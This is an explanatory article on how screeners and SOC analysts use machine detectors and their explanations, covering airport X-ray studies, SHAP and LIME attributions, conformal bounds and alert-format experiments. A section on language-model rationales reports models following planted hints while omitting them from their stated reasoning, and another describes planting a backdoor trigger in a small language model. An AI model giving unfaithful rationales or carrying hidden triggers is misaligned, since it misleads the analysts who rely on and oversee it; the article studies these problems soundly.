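Even if screeners are good at their job, they do worse when they can overrule the machine, partly because so few alarms are real. Airports project stored images of weapons and bombs into pictures of real bags to keep screeners alert, and also send testers through with dummy threats. Even so, explosives appear in only about 1–2% of the images, according to CASRA's *Science & Security Issue 25* (2021), the newsletter of a research centre in Zurich. If ten out of 1,000 bags contain explosives, a system with an 86% detection rate and a 20% false alarm rate raises about nine true alarms and 198 false ones, so only about 4% of its alarms are real.

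CASRA tested screeners on a simulated system with those two rates, but with explosives in more of the bags, so that 30% of the alarms were real. The screeners still dismissed about half of the true alarms on bare explosives. They rejected 28% of all the bags with an alarm, close to the share that held explosives. With another system, whose alarms were right half the time, they rejected 48%. A perfect screener's rejection rates would also match the share of real alarms, but these screeners often rejected the wrong bags.

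The screeners rejected more bags after true alarms than after false ones, so they weren't dismissing alarms at random. They also cleared most of the false alarms, which kept the number of needless searches low. CASRA still recommends that screeners send every bag with an alarm to a second search when fewer than half the alarms are real. Simulations suggest that a checkpoint can do this for about 5% of bags without extra staff. A system with a 20% false alarm rate would overwhelm the checkpoint, so the advice depends on machines with fewer false alarms, such as the computed tomography scanners that many airports are now buying.

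Several countries let passengers leave laptops in their bags if the checkpoint has explosives detection. This speeds up the queue but clutters the image, which can make alarms harder to judge. Huegli, Merks and Schwaninger (2022), in *Benefits of Decision Support Systems in Relation to Task Difficulty*, tested how well 100 screeners found bombs hidden in electronic devices when using a simulated detection system. The system helped when the devices lay separately in a tray, but when they stayed in the bag, screeners ignored many of the alarms and missed many bombs. The system was equally accurate in both conditions, so the experiment isolates the effect on people. A real detector might also be less accurate on the more cluttered images.

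Adrian Schwaninger, CASRA's chairman, co-wrote the two Huegli studies and those by Hättenschwiler and Chavaillaz. The agreement among these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among separate laboratories would be.

### A frame in the wrong place

Explosives detection systems do not detect knives, but a bag that wrongly sets off an explosives alarm may contain one. Researchers call it a miscue when the system frames a harmless object while the real threat is elsewhere in the image. The 2025 experiment by Huegli and colleagues involved 112 professional screeners, 99 of whom were included in the analysis. They judged 534 images of bags, including 64 with bombs, 32 with guns and 32 with knives. The system framed 48 of the bombs correctly and made 32 wrong alarms. For one group, all the wrong alarms were false alarms on harmless bags. For the second, all were miscues, half on bags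 with guns and half on bags with knives. For the third, half were false alarms and half were miscues.

Screeners in the two groups with miscues detected knives less often, by about 8 percentage points. The results for guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, were less consistent. All three groups detected between 90% and 93% of bombs, and their response times did not differ significantly.

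The 8-point loss is measured across all 32 knives, but only 16 of them came with a misplaced frame in the second group. If the whole loss fell on those 16, it was about twice as large for them. The third group saw only eight knives with misplaced frames, but did no better than the second. Huegli and colleagues suggest that screeners in the second group learned to look for another weapon whenever they saw a wrong alarm, because in their condition there always was one. The third group could not rely on this, and neither can screeners at a real airport, where most false alarms are on harmless bags. With only about 33 people per group, some of the difference may also be due to which people were in each.

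A frame probably makes screeners miss some threats because it changes the order of the search. The screener first checks whether the framed object could be an explosive. If she decides it is a block of cheese, she can easily clear the bag without properly searching the other side for a knife. If the frame had surrounded a real bomb, it would have saved her the search. The unchanged response times fit this explanation if screeners spent the usual time on each image but more of it on the framed object, although nobody recorded where they looked.

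Screeners recognised most of the misplaced frames as wrong, so they weren't over-relying on the machine in the usual sense. But they could correctly overrule the explosives alarm and still let the knife through. A study that measured only how often people corrected the machine would count this as a success. Huegli and colleagues recommend sending every bag with an alarm to a second search, which would also give staff a chance to find the knife. They would have to open the bag to find it, because a test for explosive residue doesn't detect a blade.

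### Threats without a frame

The system can also miss a threat altogether. In the 2022 experiment with electronic devices, screeners missed most of the bombs that had no frame, which the researchers attribute to over-reliance. Screeners did much better in the miscue experiment. The system framed 48 of the 64 bombs, and screeners in the groups with the best results found about 59, so they must have found at least about 11 of the 16 unframed bombs on their own.

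The bombs in the miscue experiment were easier to recognise because their parts were not hidden inside a laptop or a kettle. So screeners may compensate for the machine's misses when they know what the threat looks like, but fail when they had little chance of finding it without the machine. A researcher could separate over-reliance from difficulty by comparing how often people find an item when the system fails to frame it with how often they find the same item without the system.

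CASRA used an eye-tracking experiment on automated detection of guns and knives to study how much a correct highlight helps screeners, whether they do worse when the system misses a threat, and whether they search less attentively when they have the system. Eye tracking can distinguish a screener who never looked at the knife from one who looked but didn't recognise it. The first would need a procedure that makes her search the whole image, while more training might help the second. CASRA had not yet analysed the data when it described the experiment.

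### Dividing 33,819 bags between people and a machine

Huang and colleagues instead examined which bags people should look at in the first place. They collected 33,819 images from checkpoints at a major airport, along with the decisions of more than 100 inspectors. They then ran their detection model on the same images and asked an expert to judge both sets of decisions.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
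| Caught, of 8,627 bags to reject | 7,787 (90.3%) | 8,288 (96.1%) |
| Missed, of 8,627 bags to reject | 840 (9.7%) | 339 (3.9%) |
| Wrongly rejected, of 25,192 bags to clear | 1,224 (4.9%) | 4,952 (19.7%) |

The model caught more items than the inspectors did, but it raised four times as many false alarms. Most of the items were not weapons. Power banks accounted for 82% of the bags that inspectors rejected, and knives fell into a group of rare items that made up 1.6%. The model was less effective than the inspectors on these rare items, so its lead in the table may not extend to them.

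Neither miss rate is complete. The paper sorts the images into seven cases, such as "human right, machine wrong", but has no case for a threat that both the inspector and the machine cleared. Such a bag would either be missing from the count of 8,627 or sit among the 19,495 that both supposedly cleared correctly. A rough estimate of their number is possible. Both caught 7,448 of the threats, people alone caught 339 and the machine alone 840. If the two missed threats independently of each other, the number that both missed would be about

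$$\frac{339\times 840}{7{,}448}\approx 38.$$

If the same images were difficult for both, which seems likely, the number would be higher.

The table contains no threats that both the machine and the people missed, and this gap matters most for the strategy that Huang and colleagues call "Reject-priority". Under this strategy, the machine's rejections stand and people check only the bags it cleared, so a threat gets through only if both miss it. The reported detection rate of 100% was therefore inevitable. The strategy does combine the strengths of both, but it rejects 14,324 bags, or 42% of the total, including 5,697 harmless ones.

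Under the reverse strategy, "Clear-priority", the machine's clearances stand and people check only the bags it rejected. Because a bag is stopped only if both reject it, this strategy can't catch more threats than the better of the two would alone. The paper reports that it catches 96.1% of threats, the same as the machine alone, but that figure includes 840 threats that the machine flagged and the inspectors cleared, which would go through under this strategy. By the paper's own table, both rejected only 7,448 threats, or 86.3%, which is below the 90.3% that inspectors caught without help.

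These results are calculated from decisions that people and the model made separately. No inspector worked with the model's output, so the results do not measure whether a frame changes where people look, or whether inspectors become less attentive when they know that a machine has already checked the bag.

### Heatmaps for factory workers and radiologists

Outside security, researchers have tested whether showing people where to look works better than showing them a score alone. They often use a heatmap, or saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the model. Unlike a detector's frame, which is part of its verdict, a heatmap is usually a reconstruction of what the model used, so it may have low fidelity.

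Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues ran two experiments for *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024). All participants saw the AI's score, and half also saw a heatmap. In the first experiment, 48 workers at a Siemens factory inspected 200 images of circuit boards, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. In the second, 113 radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays. The table gives average percentages. Balanced accuracy is the average of the percentage of faulty or diseased images that people identified correctly and the percentage of normal images that they identified correctly.

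| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| Correct AI verdicts followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI verdicts overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

Heatmaps improved overall accuracy in both groups and slowed neither down. They also met a stricter test with the factory workers, who caught more of the AI's errors and accepted more of its correct verdicts. The radiologists caught fewer of its errors. Their accuracy improved because they raised fewer false alarms, but they found no more lesions than before.

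The last row is based on very few images. The AI's published detection rates imply that it misjudged only five of the circuit boards and five of the chest X-rays, so the results on its errors could easily change with different images.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps, 47 of which included a comparison without the maps. Of those 47, 26 found a benefit, 33 found no effect and 14 found harm, with many reporting more than one result. When people had to classify the image themselves, the maps mostly helped if the AI was right. They often increased agreement with the AI without making people more accurate. Domain experts usually gained little, and in one study specialists who searched sonar images for mines did not become more accurate. Maps worked better in training, where learners who received maps as feedback later classified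 new images more accurately.

### When a highlight is enough

Müller concludes that saliency maps help most when the task is to find where something is. This fits the circuit board task, where a worker who knows where to look can compare the spot with the faultless board and see that a component is missing. With a bare explosive or a faint shadow on a lung, the person also has to decide what the highlighted spot is, and the highlight doesn't help with that.

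The factory heatmap also marked anything that differed from a normal board, so it covered every kind of defect the workers had to find. An explosives system detects only one of the several threats screeners look for, so an area it leaves unframed may still contain a knife.

The highlights also differed in how often they were right. Going by the published figures, about 90% of the boards the factory AI flagged were defective. The share of correct flags was about 60% for the chest X-rays and 30% in CASRA's simulation, and it may be closer to 4% at a real checkpoint. Workers who find a defect at nearly every highlight have good reason to check the next one carefully.

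Expertise seems to matter less than these features. Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, and the heatmap raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points, nearly as much as the 7.7 points for the workers. No experiment has varied all these features within one task, so we can only guess at their relative importance. At an airport, improving one can worsen another. Adding detectors for guns and knives would leave fewer threats without a frame, but each new detector for a rare item would add false alarms, giving screeners even less reason to believe a frame.

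## Explaining why a file or a network connection was flagged

A frame on an X-ray image marks an object the screener can look at. Most security software examines things that have no picture, such as the permissions a program requests or the size and timing of network messages. These are the detector's features, and any explanation has to start from them.

A detector might flag an Android app as malware, or it might flag an office computer's traffic to the domain name system (DNS), which translates website names into numerical addresses. Attackers sometimes hide stolen data inside DNS queries, a technique known as DNS tunnelling, because many firewalls let these queries through.

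### SHAP: dividing the score among the features

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, found that a neural network trained on Android malware gave high importance to an app's requests for permission to send text messages and to read the phone's status. Permission to send texts matters because some malware earns money by secretly texting premium-rate numbers.

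A hypothetical, much simpler detector uses only these two permissions. It gives the app a malware score of 0.95 and would score other apps as follows.

| Permissions requested | Malware score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 |
| Text messages only | 0.45 |
| Phone status only | 0.15 |
| Both | 0.95 |

Together the two permissions raise the score by 0.90, and a feature attribution has to divide this rise between them. This is difficult because each permission's effect depends on whether the app has the other. Adding the text-message permission raises the score by 0.40 if the app has neither permission, but by 0.80 if it already has permission to read the phone's status.

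SHAP, a widely used attribution method, handles this with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and divides a payout fairly among players. It adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each one changes the score. For a feature $i$ in the set $N$ of all features,

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

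Here $v(S)$ is the score when only the features in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those features come before $i$. With two features, each fraction is one half:

$$\phi_{\text{text}}=\tfrac12(0.45-0.05)+\tfrac12(0.95-0.15)=0.60,$$
$$\phi_{\text{status}}=\tfrac12(0.15-0.05)+\tfrac12(0.95-0.45)=0.30.$$

The values add up to 0.90, as they must. An analyst can conclude that the text-message permission accounts for two-thirds of the rise in the score, compared with an app that has neither permission. The values don't establish that the app sends any texts, or that there is a 60% chance it is malicious, since a legitimate messaging app needs the same permission.

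The Shapley values also depend on which apps SHAP compares the app with. If SHAP instead uses a sample of ordinary apps, none of which can send texts and half of which read the phone's status, the average score is 0.10 before anything is known about the app and 0.70 when all that is known is that it can send texts. The Shapley values become 0.70 for text messages and 0.15 for phone status. The phone-status permission now looks half as important as before, although the app and the detector have not changed.

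Real detectors can have thousands of features, and even 20 features have more than a million combinations. SHAP therefore scores a random selection of altered copies of the app and estimates the Shapley values from those scores.

### LIME and LEMNA: a simple model around one verdict

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, also makes altered copies of the app and records the detector's score $f$ for each. It then fits a linear model $g$ to those scores, giving more weight $\pi_x$ to copies that resemble the original:

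$$\min_g \sum_i \pi_x(\tilde x_i)\,\bigl(f(\tilde x_i)-g(\tilde x_i)\bigr)^2.$$

Suppose the unaltered app has a weight of 1, a copy missing one permission 0.5, and a copy missing both 0.25. The best-fitting linear model then gives 0.67 to text messages and 0.37 to phone status. It predicts 0.91 for the flagged app, close to the true 0.95, but −0.13 for an app with neither permission, which isn't a possible score. A linear model can't represent that the two permissions are more suspicious together than their separate effects suggest. LIME's numbers are therefore a guide only to apps very similar to the flagged one.

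LEMNA adapts the idea to security data. It fits a weighted mixture of several linear models, so the approximation can follow a detector whose behaviour changes abruptly near the input being explained. It can also push neighbouring features towards similar weights, which suits program code because an instruction makes sense only together with those around it. But this may lead LEMNA to highlight long stretches of code. For one malicious app, Warnecke and colleagues counted 2,048 relevant features with LEMNA and 14 with another method.

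### Counterfactuals and similar past cases

Suppose the DNS detector adds 0.02 for each character in the average query and 0.01 for each query per minute, and raises an alert when the total exceeds 2. The office computer sends 90 queries a minute with an average length of 80 characters, so its score is 2.5. A counterfactual search looks for the smallest change that removes the alert:

$$\min_{x'} d(x,x') \quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=\text{benign}.$$

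Either shortening the average query to 55 characters or reducing the rate to 40 queries a minute would change the detector's decision. Which change is smaller depends on the distance measure $d$, which a developer has to choose. The search also needs limits on what may change, or it may return something impossible, such as an app without the permissions its code requires.

A counterfactual shows the analyst where the detector's threshold lies. Traffic below the threshold may still be harmful, since an attacker could send the same stolen data more slowly. Attackers would also want to know the threshold. Nadeem, Vos and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of explainable machine learning in security, warn that adversaries use explanations in much the same way as legitimate users, so organisations need to limit who can see them.

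An example-based explanation retrieves the most similar past cases and shows what each turned out to be. The nearest matches might be two real tunnels and an antivirus product that looks up file fingerprints through DNS. The analyst can then check whether the office computer runs that product. But the retrieved cases help only if earlier analysts labeled them correctly, and many SOC alerts are the first of their kind, so they may have no close match. The cases also explain the detector only if the search measures similarity the way the detector does. Otherwise they are separate evidence about the traffic, which may still be useful.

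### When the detector uses the wrong evidence

A feature can matter to a verdict because of an artefact, an accidental pattern in the training data that has nothing to do with the threat. Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt four published neural networks (two for detecting Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable source code). All four were over 90% accurate on their original data, but they found artefacts in every dataset.

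The PDF detector relied mostly on JavaScript, which appeared in 88% of the malicious files and about 6% of the harmless ones. JavaScript is a sensible clue, although an attacker might evade the detector by avoiding it. But the detector also used the number of US-letter-sized boxes in the document. One of the Android detectors treated a touchscreen, a launcher icon and internet access as signs of a harmless app, even though these are common in malware too.

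An attribution that reveals such a feature has high fidelity, because the detector did use it. A developer can respond by removing the feature or collecting better data. The analyst has a harder task, because a verdict reached for a bad reason can still be right. A PDF flagged for its page size may be malicious, so she has to look for other evidence before she closes the alert.

An analyst may be unable to check even a relevant feature. The source code detector replaced the numbers in a program with placeholders such as INT0 and INT1. An analyst who saw these highlighted might think the detector had flagged the program for putting 100 characters into a space for 50, but the detector never received the numbers. Nadeem and colleagues found studies that had replaced feature names with integers, which makes even a simple model unreadable. Of the work they reviewed, 58% aimed to help users make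 decisions, but only 14% of cases included a user study.

Some explanations lead to checkable evidence. For the GoldDream malware family, the explanation highlighted instructions from a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls, stores the information, and then sends it to an outside server. An analyst can open that function and confirm what it does.

### Testing an explanation against the detector

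To test fidelity, Warnecke and colleagues removed the features that an explanation ranked highest and measured how quickly the detector's score fell. In the two-permission example, removing the text-message permission lowers the score from 0.95 to 0.15, while removing the phone-status permission lowers it only to 0.45, so an explanation that ranks the text-message permission first does better on this test.

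The study compared SHAP, LIME and LEMNA, which need only the detector's outputs, with three methods that use its internal workings. Gradients measure how sensitive the score is to each feature. Integrated gradients add up that sensitivity along a path from a neutral input, such as all zeros, to the actual input. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the score backwards through the network and divides it among the features. The table shows averages over the four detectors.

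| Method | Score remaining as top features are removed (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher means fewer features stand out) | Overlap of top features between repeated runs | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.35 | 0.2 |
| LEMNA | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 4.8 |
| Gradients | 0.60 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.43 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
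| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.45 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.05 |

The methods that rely on random alterations produced different explanations each time they were run. For the Android detector that reads raw program instructions, repeated runs shared less than 5% of their top 50 features, so two analysts opening the same alert could see almost entirely different reasons. The other three methods had perfect overlap between runs only because they involve no randomness.

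The random methods also failed on many harmless apps. They work only if some altered copies of an app receive the opposite verdict, but deleting features from a harmless app rarely makes it look malicious. More than 65% of the apps in one Android dataset would have had an empty or meaningless explanation. An analyst asking why the detector had cleared a suspicious app would often get no useful explanation.

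Different methods often disagreed. On the source code detector, each of the six produced a different list of the top ten features. For one vulnerable piece of code, integrated gradients highlighted a function call as important, while LIME marked the same call as evidence against the verdict. The removal test can help choose between methods, but it is imperfect because an app with several features deleted may be unlike anything in the training data, and this may partly account for the detector's score.

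Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients or layer-wise relevance propagation when the detector's internals are available. Otherwise, they suggest using LIME, or training a copy of the detector on its answers and explaining the copy. Their copies shared roughly 55–70% of their top ten features with the originals. The four networks they tested had only four to six layers, so the ranking of methods may differ for larger models.

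Stability can also mean that a small change to the input should produce only a small change in the explanation. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis, 2026) measures this by dividing the change in the explanation by the change in the input. In security data, the smallest possible change is often adding or removing an entire permission. If the example app no longer read the phone's status, the Shapley value of the text-message permission would fall from 0.60 to 0.40. This large change is accurate, because the detector treats the combination of the two permissions as more suspicious. Low stability of this kind is a reason to investigate, but doesn't by itself prove low fidelity.

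Researchers have also shown that attackers can manipulate explanations so that they no longer match what the detector computed. Warnecke and colleagues considered all six methods vulnerable, although the known attacks require access to parts of the system and are harder to carry out on program code than on images. An analyst therefore shouldn't close an alert only because the explanation makes it look harmless.

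### Reasons written by a language model

Language models can summarise incidents for analysts, as Ndichu and colleagues describe, and can add a rationale. A rationale might state that an app is probably malware because it can send texts and contacts an unfamiliar server. The analyst can check both facts more easily than she can check whether they led to the verdict. If a separate detector raised the alert and the language model received only the result, the rationale is a guess about why the detector flagged the app, even if it sounds plausible.

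Even when the language model explains its own verdict, it can be wrong about the cause. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) identifies two ways this can happen. The model can state reasons that played no part in the verdict, or leave out something that did. "Faithfulness" here means the same as fidelity, and a chain of thought is the reasoning a model writes before its answer.

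One common test of a model's explanation is to plant a hint in the question and check whether the explanation mentions it. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models frequently followed such hints without mentioning them. In a SOC, the hint could be an earlier note on the ticket that reads "probably benign". The model might follow the note but write a rationale that mentions only network traffic.

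Other tests change the reasoning itself. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes asking for an answer without any reasoning, rewording the reasoning, or replacing it with meaningless text. If the answer stays the same without the reasoning, it probably didn't depend on that reasoning. *Position* (2026), a paper on training models to be consistent with themselves, describes changing the factors that the model called decisive and checking whether the answer changes accordingly. A SOC could run this test on its own alerts. For example, an analyst could delete the text-message permission from the description of the app and ask the model again.

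The evidence on the faithfulness of newer models is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, were substantially more faithful than similar models without reasoning training. But the comparison used only one kind of hint on one set of exam questions, and the models are no longer new. The same paper cites work suggesting that a model's internal reasoning may be more faithful than the answer it displays, and analysts usually see the answer. Literature summaries also conflict on model size. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* reports more doubts about larger models, while *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* reports that larger models were generally more faithful.

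*Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites 2025 work that found a model's reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to find the answer. Research from 2026 found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. A rationale for a difficult investigation may therefore deserve more trust than one for an alert the model can classify at once, though these experiments did not test security alerts.

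### Readable rules with a conformal guarantee

Some detectors consist of rules that people can read directly. Narteni, Carlevaro and colleagues (2023), in *CONFIDERAI*, combined such a detector with conformal prediction and tested it on ten datasets, two of which concerned DNS tunnelling. Each rule sets limits on certain features and so marks out a box in the space of possible inputs. The nonconformity score for a label $y$ multiplies together a term for every matching rule $r_k$ that predicts it:

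$$s(x,y)=\prod_k \hat\tau(x,r_k)\,\bigl(1-R(r_k)\bigr).$$

The term $\hat\tau$ is larger when the item lies near the edge of a box or where boxes for opposite labels overlap. $R$, the quality of the rule, is the share of its class that it catches multiplied by one minus its false positive rate. An item well inside the box of a good attack rule therefore has a low score for "attack".

The researchers set the threshold on 10,000 calibration examples, then selected the items whose prediction set was {attack} alone. They call these items the conformal critical set, an idea from *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification* (2024), which also tested it on DNS tunnelling. They then trained new rules to describe the items. On one of the DNS datasets, the best original attack rule caught 35% of attacks, and 91% of its matches were attacks. For the best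 new rule, these figures were 45% and 95%.

The conformal guarantee covers the prediction sets but not the new rules. At a 5% error rate, the sets for this dataset omitted the true label for 3.9% of all connections, but for 6.3% of attacks. The best new rule's 95% precision was measured on test data in which, the published figures imply, about half of the connections were attacks. The rule matched about 3% of legitimate connections, so on a network where 0.1% of connections are attacks, only about 1.5% of its matches would be attacks.

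In an earlier version of the work, Carlevaro, Narteni and colleagues drew a region around the critical set instead of training new rules. They wrote that conformity in this region is "expected but not guaranteed". The same caution applies to the rules, because they also only approximate the critical set. A readable rule may still be uninformative. The new rule requires a statistic called sA to be at most 1.52 and another called sQ to be above 0.56, and an analyst can't tell from this what to look for in the traffic.

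Yapicioglu's *Uncertainty Considerations of Explainable AI in Data-Driven Systems* uses explanations to show where a conformal predictor's uncertainty comes from. Her method alters one feature at a time, recalibrates, and records how coverage and set size change. It could show which measurement most often causes the DNS detector to include both labels in its set. The guarantee applies to the sets, not to the ranking of features.

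### Conformal bounds on the explanation itself

Shakhovska and colleagues use the conformal method to set a lower bound on an explanation's fidelity and an upper bound on its instability. For fidelity, a SOC could take 99 past alerts, remove the top features in each explanation, and measure how far the detector's score falls. Suppose the tenth smallest drop is 0.30. By the rank argument behind prediction sets, the next explanation has at least a 90% chance of producing a drop of 0.30 or more, provided the alerts are exchangeable. This guarantee covers the result of the removal test, averaged over alerts. It doesn't mean that the alert is real or that the highlighted features make sense as evidence.

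The same researchers prove that checking a model's predictions can't replace checking how it works. In their proof, they take a reliable model and make a copy that gives heavy weight to a feature that is always zero in the test data. The two models give identical answers on every test item, so they have the same accuracy and conformal coverage. When the feature becomes nonzero in real use, the copy's answers change. In a simulation of this, the reliable model was 82% accurate and the copy was 41% accurate.

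A backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone plants during training, works this way. In another experiment, the researchers planted a rare phrase in the training data of a small language model that classified Telegram messages. Coverage on clean messages stayed at 88–90%, while the trigger's success rate rose from 39% to 99%.

However, the theorem uses "fidelity" in an unusual sense. It compares the copy's sensitivity to each feature with that of the reliable model, so even a perfectly accurate explanation of the copy would count as unfaithful. The result is therefore about detecting that a model has changed. SHAP explanations of ordinary alerts wouldn't reveal the change either if they compared each item with an all-zero input, because they would assign zero importance to a feature that is absent from both.

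The proof implies that if a SOC buys a detector and the vendor provides only its verdicts, the SOC can't rule out such a hidden weakness before deployment, however many test files it runs. Shakhovska and colleagues suggest that the vendor or an independent evaluator with access to the model's internals should check for it instead.

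## Explanation formats tested on security alerts

An explanation can match what the detector computed and still not help the analyst. To test whether it helps, researchers have to give people alerts with known answers and compare the decisions they make when shown different explanations. Few have done this with security alerts. Interviews about what analysts would like to see are more common, as are experiments on explanations outside security.

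### What analysts ask for

In 2013, attackers stole customers' card data from the American retailer Target. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that a new malware detector had correctly raised an alarm, and that Target's SOC in Bangalore passed it on to the one in Minneapolis, which did nothing. The staff there apparently had too little reason to believe the alarm. The detector could have deleted the malware automatically, but staff had switched that function off. SOCs often do this because they don't trust tools that raise many false alarms.

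The same researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 people at seven SOCs, five of them in the UK. Of those surveyed, 14 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and 18 agreed that detection needs a human in the loop. Interviewees complained about alarms that came without reasons or didn't account for the organisation's circumstances. One customer sold furniture called a "drop table", which is also a database command for deleting data, so every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off without missing real attacks, but an analyst who sees the words that triggered the alarm can dismiss it in seconds.

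Another team saw a surge in unusual network traffic and eventually learned that colleagues had installed a new security tool without telling them. No explanation of the detector's reasoning could have mentioned the installation, because the detector had no record of it. Alahmadi and colleagues therefore want alarms to be contextual as well as explainable. Only two of the 20 survey respondents used tools based on machine learning, so most of these complaints probably concern handwritten rules.

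Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24 about explanations from AI systems. Interviewees wanted to see indicators first, such as where an email came from or whether a domain was known to be malicious, and then the next steps to take. They rarely mentioned using graphs of feature contributions when an alert first came in. One SOC manager said a confidence percentage would mean more with some context about how the system produced it.

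Some of these requests would do little to help analysts check alerts. The researchers propose giving junior analysts a one-line summary and an instruction, such as "quarantine this computer", with the details hidden until someone investigates further. That would save time, but the instruction would be another verdict to accept or reject. Participants were also willing to accept output from less accurate systems if the explanation seemed relevant and backed by evidence, which could lead to over-reliance. The study recorded what people said they would do, and many joined through personal contacts, so it can't show how often analysts would accept a wrong verdict.

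### When explanations improve decisions

Experiments outside security give reason to worry about this. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from the American law school entrance test. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, so each could plausibly correct the other. People and the AI together did better than either alone, which Rogha (2023), in *Explain to Decide*, calls complementary team performance. Adding explanations did not increase this gain, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether the advice was right or wrong.

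Earlier studies found that explanations improved accuracy only when the AI alone beat both the person and the combined team. In that situation, anything that makes people agree with the AI more often will raise their accuracy, even if they check its output less. Any study of security alerts that uses a good detector could have the same problem.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested ways to make people think before agreeing with an AI. Depending on the version of the experiment, participants had to decide before seeing the AI's answer, wait for it, or ask for it. These designs, known as cognitive forcing, reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer and an explanation straight away, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Analysts' preferences in interviews may therefore be a poor guide to what helps them catch errors.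 In *ContextBuddy* (2025), Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that cognitive forcing can also lead to under-reliance, particularly among experienced analysts who distrust AI.

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos and colleagues treat checking an AI's answer as a choice in which people weigh effort against benefit. Participants looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made the answer easier to check. They helped less when the maze was easy or the explanation was hard to follow. The money participants could earn for correct answers also affected how much they over-relied.

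The trade-off is easy to write down for a SOC. If a share $e$ of verdicts is wrong, each uncaught error costs $L$ hours and a check takes $c$ hours and always finds the error, checking is worthwhile when

$$eL>c.$$

Suppose 5% of verdicts are wrong and an uncaught error wastes ten hours on average. A check is then worth up to half an hour of an analyst's time, so an explanation that shortens it from 40 minutes to ten makes it worth doing. In practice, the analyst's own incentive to check is weaker. Alahmadi and colleagues note that some SOCs judge analysts by the number of tickets they close, so time spent checking counts against her, while the organisation suffers most of the harm from a missed attack.

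Fok and Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps only as far as it lets a person verify the answer, and that in most tasks no explanation makes this easy. A person can check a maze solution by following the highlighted path to the exit. But a list of feature contributions for a flagged app doesn't show whether the app is malware, even if it accurately describes how the detector works.

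Some security explanations are easier to check, more like those for the maze. *PROVEX* (2025) explains alerts from a detector that analyses which programs started which others and what files they opened. In its example, a web server starts a command shell, which had never happened before, and the shell then reads the computer's list of user accounts. The analyst can look up both events and ask the administrator about them. The evidence that these explanations are useful is limited to peers' feedback and the developers' own analysis of one attack, so nobody has yet shown that SOC analysts make better decisions with them.

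### Confidence bars, rationales and counterfactuals

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) provides the most direct comparison of explanation formats on security alerts. Half of the 24 participants were security analysts, and half were graduate students with a background in IT security. Each participant classified 16 simulated alerts, four with each format, as real threats, benign anomalies or false positives. The screen showed the addresses involved, related events, a risk score and a recommendation from the AI.

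The confidence format used a continuous bar to show how sure the AI was. The written rationale was two or three sentences that a GPT model generated from a fixed template. The counterfactual described a change that would have altered the recommendation, such as the source address not being on a list of known threats. It sometimes included sliders for trying other values. The hybrid combined a confidence bar with a rationale that opened on a click, but it had no counterfactual.

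| | Confidence bar | Written rationale | Counterfactual | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions (%) | 65 | 71 | 78 | 82 |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Self-rated trust (0–100) | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Answers changed after reading (%) | 12 | 18 | 19 | 23 |

People made significantly more correct decisions with either the hybrid or the counterfactual than with the confidence bar or the rationale. The hybrid's lead over the counterfactual was not significant. It was about four correct decisions out of the 96 made with each format (24 people, four alerts each).

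Nobody judged alerts without an aid, so the results rank the formats but don't show whether any of them is better than no aid. The confidence bar could even have made people worse at judging alerts. The study recorded people's first judgements and counted how often they changed them after reading the explanation. With the hybrid, they changed 23% of their answers, so at least 59% of their first answers must have been right. The accuracy of those first answers would have been a useful baseline, but Rajhans doesn't report it. The paper calls the 23% "justified" reversals, although its definition counts every change, including changes from right to wrong.

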